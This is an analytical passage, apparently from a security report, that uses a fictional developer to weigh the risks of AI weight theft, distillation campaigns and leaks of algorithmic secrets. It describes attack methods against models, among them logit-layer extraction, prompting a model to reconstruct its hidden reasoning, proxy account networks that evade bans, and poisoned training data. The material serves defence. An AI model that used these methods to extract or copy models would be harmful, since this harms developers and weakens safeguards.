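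Of the 38 attack vectors in the table, the number with more than a 60% chance of working rises from none for an amateur to two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. A developer facing OC5 can't concentrate on just a few vectors, because most of them are likely to work.

However, Calder can't copy these scores into its register. RAND had its experts imagine an average technology company with only basic, widely available protections, roughly SL1. Calder is at SL3, so many of the attacks should be harder there. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 5 for outdated software doesn't mean an 80% chance of losing the model.

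The scores also leave out the chance that anyone tries to steal the weights. They do account for whether an attacker who wants the weights would be willing to take a particular step, given its cost and danger. An intelligence service might rule out an armed break-in on those grounds, for example, but the scores don't measure whether that service has any interest in Calder.

Some rows of scores deserve more weight than others. Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores, and finally discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Since some gave ranges or opinions in words, RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if there were known cases of it. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about weaker attackers.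 They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human spies, and what the strongest states can do, which are the cases where Calder most needs help. They were very unsure about the AI-specific attacks, including distillation, and RAND warned that these could change very rapidly.

### From one attempt to a year's risk

Calder still needs the number of attempts. It could begin with RAND's estimate that a top cyber-capable nation can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose two such nations each run 100, aim 6% of them at frontier AI developers, and spread those evenly over four companies. Calder then faces

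2 × 100 × 0.06 ÷ 4 = 3 attempts a year.

Only the 100 comes from a source, and it is a capacity, which may differ from the number of operations a state actually runs. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so the scale is plausible. The 6% is made up, and only people who work for the attackers know the real figure.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one theft in a year with *n* attempts is

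1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

For three attempts, Calder gets these results:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss to Calder | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | $285 million | $14.3 billion |
| 20% | 48.8% | $976 million | $48.8 billion |

The first row is close to Calder's original 12%, but Calder invented the inputs to both, so the agreement is no reason for confidence. The difference between the rows is more informative, because 5% and 20% would both score 1 on RAND's scale. So would 0.1%, which gives a yearly chance of only 0.3%. A team that reads a 1 as "not a concern" may be overlooking anything from a negligible risk to an even chance of losing the weights within a year.

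### Attackers don't behave like dice

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real attacks differ from this in several ways, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

Suppose an operation needs four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps were independent, the operation would succeed about 6% of the time. But an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled, or has found that Calder's defences are worse than they looked. If that raises the chance of each later step to 80%, the operation succeeds about 26% of the time. Attackers can also try another vector when one fails. With three independent ways to complete each step, at 50% each, the operation succeeds about 59% of the time. RAND accepts that scoring vectors one at a time doesn't capture an attacker's ability to combine them creatively.

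Dependence between separate operations has the opposite effect. Suppose all three of this year's attackers rely on the same flaw, which has a 20% chance of existing. Either all three succeed or none do, so the yearly chance of a theft is 20%, well below the 48.8% in the table. But if Calder discovers one theft, it should assume the other two attackers also have the weights.

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of harm along the other. Suppose Calder scores likelihood 1 below 10%, 2 from 10 to 50%, and 3 above that. It scores harm 1 below $1 billion, 2 from $1 billion to $50 billion, and 3 above that. Then it multiplies the scores:

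| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the master file | 9% (1) | $100 billion (3) | 3 | $9 billion |
| Criminals shut Calder down for ransom | 55% (3) | $2 billion (2) | 6 | $1.1 billion |

The matrix ranks the ransom attack first, with twice the theft's score, although the theft has about eight times the expected harm. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices are generally prone to such errors, which are worst when the likelier risks tend to be less harmful. In that case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An AI developer's register probably fits this pattern, with frequent minor intrusions and rare catastrophic thefts. Narrower bands would help, but Calder already has both numbers and can multiply them.

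A more serious difficulty is threat shifting, since attackers look at the defences before they choose a target. Suppose an attempt on central storage has a 20% chance of success and an attempt on the bank's copy has a 15% chance. A sensible thief goes for central storage. Calder then spends heavily and cuts the chance there to 5%. The thief switches to the bank, so Calder's risk falls by only 5 percentage points, rather than the 15 it would have fallen if the thief had kept attacking central storage. The money Calder spent to get central storage below 15% doesn't reduce its risk until it also makes the bank's copy harder to steal.

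Gerald Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers can research their options before acting, and so may know things that the defender doesn't. Even unbiased, perfectly calibrated experts working for the defender can therefore give the wrong probabilities for what an informed attacker will do.

Calder's register shows how large the effect could be. The weights are in 12 places. Suppose each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a thief could use, independently of the others. If thieves picked a place at random, they would succeed 5% of the time. A thief who quietly examines all 12 first, and attacks only where there is a flaw, has a

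1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

chance of finding a way in. Calder's 5% may be an excellent estimate for each place and still be about nine times too low for this thief.

The security-level method works better against an informed attacker because it requires defences on every feasible route, not just the one the attacker is expected to take. But those defences cover only the system that has reached the level, and in Calder's case the bank is outside that system.

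### Which guess the decision depends on

Rough estimates can still be useful despite these objections, because Calder doesn't need an accurate number if it would make the same decision anyway. Calder can use them to find out which assumptions matter, then focus its effort on those.

Take the move from SL3 to SL4 at $400 million a year. Suppose now that SL4 would cut an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 5% per attempt. The yearly saving depends on the number of attempts and on whose losses Calder counts:

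| Attempts | Fall in yearly chance of theft | Saving, counting only Calder's loss | Saving, counting everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 1.5 points | $30 million | $1.5 billion |
| One a year | 15 points | $300 million | $15.3 billion |
| Two a year | 26 points | $525 million | $26.8 billion |
| Three a year | 35 points | $691 million | $35.2 billion |

If Calder counts only its own loss, SL4 is worth buying with two attempts a year but not with one. Nobody outside the attackers' organisations could reliably tell which rate is correct, so Calder can't use this calculation to decide. If Calder counts everyone's losses, SL4 is worth buying in every row, and would be as long as serious attempts came at least about once in 38 years. This would hold even if the $100 billion figure were far too high, because with one attempt a year, the harm to others would only have to exceed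 about $700 million.

Calder should first decide whether it is responsible for harm to people outside the company, rather than spend months refining its estimate of how often foreign spies will attack. Responsibility is a question for its board and for governments, and they can't answer it with threat intelligence.

The table also depends on SL4 making every route harder. If Calder upgrades its own storage but leaves the bank's copy where a thief has a 20% chance of getting it, an attacker who can choose between the two will still succeed 20% of the time, and the $400 million will not have lowered the risk in any row. Calder can check this assumption without knowing anything about its attackers, and it should deal with the bank's copy before it pays for SL4.

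## Value that can be taken without copying the weights

Even if Calder deals with the bank's copy, moves to SL4 and never loses a file, a competitor can still open an account, ask the model a few million questions and train its own model on the answers. Someone with a researcher's password can also run the model on Calder's servers. Neither copies the weights, so all eight rows of Calder's register would stay the same.

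### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation involves a stronger model (the teacher) and a weaker one (the student). The distiller writes prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. If the teacher answers prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y_T*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y_t* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*_(*t*−1)),

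where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A student that gives that token a 10% chance scores 2.3 on it, and one that gives it a 60% chance scores 0.5. Over billions of tokens, this makes the student answer more and more like the teacher. But the student's weights are different numbers, often in a different architecture, so it never contains a copy of the teacher's file.

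Distillers can collect grades and tasks from a model as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had its model Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A distiller can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Other distillers may want the teacher model to write tens of thousands of these tasks.

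Much distillation is ordinary practice. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the big AI companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distil other companies' models for research. Developers object when a competitor distils their models against their terms of use to build a rival model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as transferring abilities "with minimal performance loss". This claim is most plausible when a developer distils its own model, because it can use as many prompts as it likes and see the teacher's full output probabilities. An outsider usually sees only text, and only on the subjects it asked about. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects a first round of training on a teacher's answers to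 help most when a model enters a new field, such as the physics covered by a benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. After that, the student's developer still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning.

Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, which makes sense because training data made up of programming answers contains few refusals. But refusals also limit what a distiller can collect. If Calder's model won't explain how to make a biological weapon, a distiller can't train on its explanation, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the refusals and ask. So theft is probably still worse than distillation for the most dangerous abilities. Hacking may be an exception, since a distilled model that becomes much better at programming is likely to become better at finding software flaws too.

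### From the last layer to the reasoning

An outsider can sometimes recover some of a model's weights through its public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts someone sends. The researchers could find *h* by collecting more than *h* lists and counting the directions. They could then calculate the matrix itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

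That was one layer of many, and the attack depended on interface features that revealed information about the scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The result is now mainly useful as a reminder that small interface details can matter.

Distillers have since become more interested in reasoning traces, the intermediate working that many models write before they answer. If the teacher answers a hard problem with "42", the student has one token to imitate. The working shows how to solve similar problems and might give the student thousands of tokens. Developers therefore often hide or shorten these traces. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts got around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

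Hiding the reasoning traces may not be enough to protect them. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported in October that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which shortens a long session so that the model can continue it. According to Xint, the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Xint described a possible saving and did not report that a competitor had used the flaw. Calder's register therefore needs a separate entry for hidden reasoning that includes every place where the system stores it or passes it on.

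### What Anthropic and the agencies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in June, in a letter reported by Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. The letter counted almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's figures are:

| Accused firm | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
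|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by AI agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the firms in its February post got access through commercial proxy services, which run large networks of accounts, replace banned accounts, and mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Each prompt could look harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced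 them to the firms through internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched particular employees. The post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check much of it.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Over that period, the traffic works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is what a busy programmer might send.

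Other developers have made similar claims. The security publication Lawfare noted that Google had described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked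 one, and tested the answers for signs that a developer had tampered with them.

None of the six firms immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Moonshot later declined to comment to AFP, and Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter in June. China's Commerce Ministry did respond, calling the crackdown on distillation a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In an earlier statement on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the firms would need the second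 as a defence only if they had distilled models.

### How much the distillers gained

Few people who follow the subject doubt that some Chinese labs distil. Xu (2026), who visited the three labs that Anthropic accused in February, takes the practice for granted in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* and examines the reasons for it. People mostly disagree about how much distillation has contributed to these labs' models.

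The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development and say it greatly shortens their timelines and cuts their costs. The White House had made a more modest claim in an April memorandum. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the memorandum said that the distillers couldn't reproduce the full abilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell more cheaply.

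The advisory is least convincing where it matches specific teacher models to specific student models. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates as written are inconsistent. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 likely had no effect on K3 as a teacher. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

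The number of exchanges measures how much the firms took, not how much their models improved. Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, that is 300 million tokens, which would cost $15,000 at Calder's prices. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. If Anthropic's count were anywhere near complete, adding the price of the answers would hardly change that figure. The larger saving would be what DeepSeek would otherwise have spent developing the same abilities, and nobody has published a figure for that.

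The distillers' behaviour is the best evidence that the gain is substantial. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A firm wouldn't run thousands of accounts and react that fast for data it considered worthless. Measuring the gain would require training the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and only the accused firms could do that with their own models.

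Almost everyone arguing about distillation has a commercial interest in it. American developers compete with the firms they accuse. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, and Meta used distillation to train a model it released in August. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Calder therefore shouldn't count on recovering its losses in court.

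### Using the model where it is

An intruder who can use the model inside Calder doesn't need to copy it, buy chips or write serving software. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor and used it this way. A foreign state could do weapons research on Calder's servers at Calder's expense, perhaps with a version of the model that has no safeguards.

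A single server is enough to plan an attack, and it produces only 0.2% of the tokens that Calder's customers use, an amount small enough to overlook.

The harm from this kind of misuse depends on how long it lasts. If Calder has the same chance *p* of noticing the intruder each day, the intruder will have the model for an average of

1 ÷ *p* days.

If Calder has a 1% chance of noticing the misuse each day, it will take 100 days on average to notice, and with a 10% chance it will take ten. Calder can then close the account to stop the misuse, although the intruder keeps any answers already obtained. Noticing a completed theft doesn't get the file back. Money spent on monitoring should therefore reduce the harm from unauthorised use more reliably than the harm from theft.

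RAND's restricted interface, which lets staff use the weights but not copy them, is a good defence against theft. But if 70 of Calder's 80 people move to it, a thief has 70 fewer accounts that could be used to copy the weights, while an intruder who only wants the model's answers can still use any of the 80. Calder would need separate limits on what and how much each account may request, and someone to read the logs.

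### Secrets inside the weights

A developer may put algorithmic secrets into the weights when it trains a model on its own research notes, code and discussions so that the model can help researchers. Banerjee also mentioned models that keep learning during use, which could pick up secrets from researchers' questions. A reader objected that current frontier models don't reveal the insights used to train them, and doubted that their training data included this information.

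The objection is reasonable for models sold to the public, because the developer has good reason to keep its secrets out of them. It is weaker for a research assistant that only staff can use, because knowledge of the company's methods would make the assistant useful. Calder could test this by putting a few invented but plausible results into the training documents, then having someone question the finished model about them. If the model repeats the invented results, it has probably learned real ones too. Failure to extract them would be weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned real ones, because a more skilled questioner might succeed.

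Suppose only 20 of Calder's 600 employees may read the notes on its best training technique, but Calder trains an assistant on those notes and lets all 600 use it. The other 580 can now ask the assistant about the technique. Calder has undone its compartmentalisation (dividing information so that each person or system can reach only what the work needs) without anyone breaking a rule. A safer design would keep the notes out of training and let the assistant look them up only for people who already have permission to read them.

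Training on internal documents links two rows of the register that Calder would otherwise assess separately. Someone who steals the assistant's weights may get both the model and some of the secrets, so Calder would have to rate the loss of that copy as more serious. A security-level framework has a similar problem if a developer chooses SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its secrets. Once the secrets are in a model, a thief who can question it may not need to break into the notes, and any copy or fine-tuned variant of the model must also be protected as a store of secrets.

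### Putting a price on ordinary queries

Calder can add "outputs" to its register as a ninth row, but for the likelihood column it has to estimate the chance that somebody collects enough of them to build a competing model. The chance that outputs leave the company this year is 100%, because Calder sells them, and almost all of them should leave.

Suppose a distiller sends Calder 16 million prompts, about as many as Anthropic reported in February, and gets 2,000 tokens back each time. The total, 32 billion tokens, is what Calder produces for all its customers in just under nine hours. The distiller would pay $1.6 million at full price, and running the model would cost Calder $640,000. Calder would record a profit of nearly $1 million, or less if the distiller used cheap subscriptions. Any loss would come later, when customers left for the distiller's model, and no single query would have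 caused it.

Calder could price the campaign as a whole. Suppose the student could eventually cost Calder $200 million in business, and the distiller gets most of the benefit early, so that after *n* million exchanges the loss is

$200 million × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/5)).

The shape of the curve is an assumption, and so is the 5. The losses would be:

| Exchanges before Calder stops the campaign | Loss to Calder |
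|---|---|
| 1 million | $36 million |
| 4 million | $110 million |
| 8 million | $160 million |
| 16 million | $192 million |

On this curve, stopping the campaign after the first million saves $156 million, compared with $32 million for stopping it halfway. If the distiller moves to each new model as it comes out, as MiniMax did, the curve starts again each time. Even a developer that can't put an exact value on its outputs can therefore conclude that detecting a campaign early matters much more than eventually blocking most of it.

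Early detection means acting on weak evidence. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Suppose Calder has 2 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 2% of the rest would flag 21,600 distillers and 39,520 honest customers, so nearly two in three flagged accounts would be innocent.

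This matters because the agencies also suggest that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security adds that developers can secretly route these users to weaker models. If Calder did either to everyone its detector flagged, it would secretly sell a worse product to tens of thousands of honest people. It should probably ask for more proof of identity first and alter answers only for accounts it has investigated.

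A security-level framework avoids the pricing problem, but its controls are poorly suited to distillation. To stop a campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, SL3's query limit would have to be below 26 exchanges per account a day, which many honest programmers would reach in a morning. RAND lists distillation as an attack vector, but its levels are meant to prevent theft of the weights, and a distiller doesn't need the weights. Calder could fully meet SL4 and keep its weights secret, yet still lose much of the model's commercial value through the access it sells to customers.

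The SL5 draft names outputs as a critical asset, but the isolation it calls for would reduce distillation mainly because few outsiders could use the model.

### Recording flows as well as items

A register lists what Calder holds at one moment, whereas distillation and unauthorised use happen over weeks and through several channels. Calder could add a second record, with one row for each regular flow of something valuable:

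| Flow | Who receives it | What could build up over time | What to add together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sold directly | Customers | Training data for a rival | Similar prompts across linked accounts |
| Answers sold through cloud providers and resellers | Customers Calder may not know | The same | Totals from every provider |
| Reasoning traces | Calder's logs and other systems that handle them | Better training data | Every place that stores them |
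| Internal use of the model | Staff and anyone with their passwords | Research or attack plans | Use per person and project |
| Internal documents used in training | The next model | Secrets in its weights | Documents by sensitivity |

The last column is the main addition. In the 16-million-prompt campaign, 24,000 accounts would send an average of 667 prompts each, so an alarm set at 10,000 prompts per account would never go off. If Calder can link the accounts through shared payments or near-identical prompts, it can set an alarm at 100,000 prompts for the whole group and catch the campaign before it is 1% complete.

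Such a record would also have exposed the problem with the research assistant before training began, because someone would have had to write down that notes meant for 20 people were about to be used to train a model that 600 could use. The Intel method already traces how power over one asset gives power over another, so Calder has the beginnings of this record and would need to add amounts and dates.

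The flow record doesn't assign a monetary value to anything, and its accuracy depends on Calder's ability to link accounts, which proxy services work hard to prevent. Calder would also see only its own share of a campaign. If the distiller spread its 16 million prompts evenly over four developers, each would see 4 million and might judge the traffic too small to act on. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic has asked Congress to make this easier, because it thinks antitrust rules discourage competitors from sharing information.

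## Protecting algorithmic secrets

A competitor that distils Calder's model can imitate its answers but doesn't learn how to train the next one. For that it would need Calder's algorithmic secrets, which it could get without moving much data. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a half-hour explanation comes to about 27 kilobytes of text. Calder's weights are more than 70 million times as large. With a network limit of 1 megabit a second, the weights would take 185 days to send, but the explanation would take only about a fifth of a second. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from explaining the secrets in person.

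RAND has a separate framework for protecting algorithmic secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers what a developer would have to do to keep its know-how from each of the five classes of attacker.

### What counts as an algorithmic secret

RAND's term is "algorithmic insights", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them more efficient or more capable. The definition covers both an idea and the code that puts it into practice. It leaves out weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge in a proprietary form. The study sorts insights into three categories:

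| Category | What it improves | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and training-time | How a developer designs and trains the base model | The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models; rules for dividing a computing budget between model size and data |
| Post-training | What the finished base model can do, usually at low cost | Training on people's judgements of which answers are better (RLHF); fine-tuning through a small set of changes to the weights |
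| Inference and deployment | How fast, cheaply or well the model runs | Storing weights in fewer bits; having the model reason step by step |

The experts RAND consulted also discussed the value of knowing what doesn't work. If Calder has spent $5 million finding out that a promising method fails on large models, a rival who hears about the result can save the $5 million. Companies are unlikely to include failed experiments when they list their valuable secrets.

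A thief who cannot apply a secret can still sell it to someone who can. RAND uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to illustrate what such a buyer would gain. Anyone who had learned the method before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained afterwards much easier to use, although the method alone would not have given them a model to run.

### Small secrets can be the valuable ones

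According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how a secret is likely to leak, and two more determine how much a thief would want it. Here they are for two invented secrets of Calder's:

| Property | Question | Two-line change to the training method | 40,000-line training system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to take? | One sentence | Most of the code |
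| Access | Who needs it for their work? | 20 researchers | 60 engineers |
| Medium | Where is it? | Code, notes, memory | Mostly code |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | No | Hardly |
| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | On almost any model | Mainly on Calder's hardware |
| Shelf life | How long will it give an advantage? | Perhaps a year | Perhaps three years |

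The system is harder to steal and would stay useful for longer, but a rival could apply the two-line change to its own models within a week.

RAND found no strong connection between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. This is a plausible judgement, but nobody has a priced list of secrets to test it on. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is compact and works almost anywhere. Participants at RAND's workshop said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Calder's ideas lack the protection that its weights get from their size.

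### Twenty experts and 44 attack vectors

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. Beforehand, they filled in worksheets about which attacks were feasible and which security measures would help. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually.

According to the study's methods chapter, the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which RAND added up and converted to a 1-to-5 scale. RAND then compared the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences to get a "gap score". If the comparison is a simple subtraction, an attack rated 4 against defences rated 2 gives a gap of 2, which suggests that the security level is too weak. A negative gap suggests that the level is stricter than necessary. RAND used these gaps to adjust its security levels.

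A top score made this way doesn't necessarily mean that experts think an attack is very likely to work. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 60% chance of working, all 20 might call it feasible and it would get the top score, whereas in the 2024 study a 5 meant a chance above 80%. Outsiders also can't check individual scores, because the appendix the study cites for them is about compartmentalisation.

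Four of the experts knew security engineering, four had led security teams, and three specialised in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The group was therefore better placed to judge attacks than to judge how much the defences would slow research.

The result is a catalogue of 44 attack vectors. RAND says it carried over 38 from the study of weights and added six, though it must also have merged and split some, because the totals changed in nearly every category:

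| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for secrets | New for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | – |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | – |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | – |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoned training data that later makes a model leak secrets |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside a building; surveillance from inside it |
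| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | – |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees; elicitation |

Algorithmic secrets can be stolen in more ways than weights can, and most of the additional ways involve watching, listening or talking. A hidden microphone might pick up a whole training method in one meeting, but it can at best help an attacker take a first step towards stealing 2 terabytes of weights. The Soviet Union hid a listening device in a carved wooden seal that it gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945, and American intelligence didn't find it until 1952. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers read sensitive information off screens and desks in 91% of their attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes.

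The experts were most concerned about human intelligence. Elicitation, one of the new vectors, means steering a seemingly innocent conversation so that someone reveals a secret without noticing. At a conference dinner, a stranger might complain that training keeps failing above a certain model size and ask how Calder's researcher gets around it. Researchers like to help with such problems, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees pose a similar problem because they may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

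The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, social engineering, and obtaining leaks through former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because of defenders' mistakes. An organisation's own AI tools can add to the danger, as Calder's research assistant did. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat let attackers extract code from private repositories.

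### Five levels of separation

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five classes of attacker and come on top of the levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with one ordinary request. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe, developed by another team, depends on that data. If she worked at Calder, the levels would look like this:

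| Level | How she gets her answer | What a thief with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a shared chat channel | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's files | The recipe, and every other team's secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks, and the other team sends a summary | Her own team's secrets and the summary |
| ISL3 | A colleague cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised summary and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but a run of unusual requests raises an alarm |
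| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to her | The same, but Calder can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on her request, and two people bring the summary on a disk | Her own team's secrets and at most that summary |

ISL1 is ordinary good practice. Calder keeps its test models off the public internet and runs intrusion-detection software on its computers. Outsiders cannot easily get in, but anyone who does can look around freely.

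At ISL2, managers use their own judgement to share sensitive research only with people who need it, and no system enforces this. Calder also encrypts its laptops, trains staff to expect spies, and has a procedure for people who leave. RAND thinks these measures are cheap for what they achieve. The study isn't entirely clear about where the informal stage ends, because its summary table puts lists of authorised people at ISL2 but its detailed description puts them at ISL3.

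ISL3 formalises the compartments. Each gets a meaningless codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and computer systems enforce the boundaries. Researchers can't use their own laptops or USB drives and must clear their desks, and Calder makes sure nobody can read a screen through a window. Software builds a profile of each employee's normal behaviour and flags anything that departs from it.

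At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who takes over every server in one can't read the files in another. The operating system tracks secret files and blocks anyone from copying them, or anything made from them, to an unauthorised location. Calder can also plant slightly altered recipes and trace a leak by seeing which version turns up elsewhere. Staff face much tighter restrictions than at ISL3. Some must report personal relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and take holidays so that a stand-in might notice something wrong. Guards may search people as they leave.

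ISL5 separates people as well as data. Nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments can belong to another, and someone who moves between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period. All work happens in secure buildings, and staff may have to live on site. Different compartments buy from different suppliers. Some secrets are open only to people cleared by one country's government and are not routinely shared with foreign staff. A developer that recruits internationally would have to keep some of its best researchers off its most important work.

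### What the compartments achieve

Suppose 100 researchers at Calder know all of its algorithmic secrets, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on this year, the same figure as for insiders who can read the weights. The chance that at least one of them leaks the secrets this year is then about 9.5%.

Splitting the 100 people into five compartments of 20, each with a fifth of the secrets, leaves the chance of any leak at 9.5%, because the number of people is the same. But the average share of secrets lost in a year falls from 9.5% to 2%, and if leaks are independent, the chance of losing all five compartments is about three in a billion.

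This calculation understates Calder's risk, because somebody has to decide how the five parts fit together in the next model. If ten senior researchers belong to every compartment, there is a 1% chance that one of them passes on everything. Those ten would account for nearly all the risk of a total loss. ISL5 addresses this by barring anyone from belonging to more than one top compartment, but RAND acknowledges that the rule is particularly hard to follow in AI research, which often requires people to combine ideas from several areas.

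RAND's experts agreed that compartments are essential and that insiders and spies are the main danger, and they largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought a developer couldn't resist a state without them.

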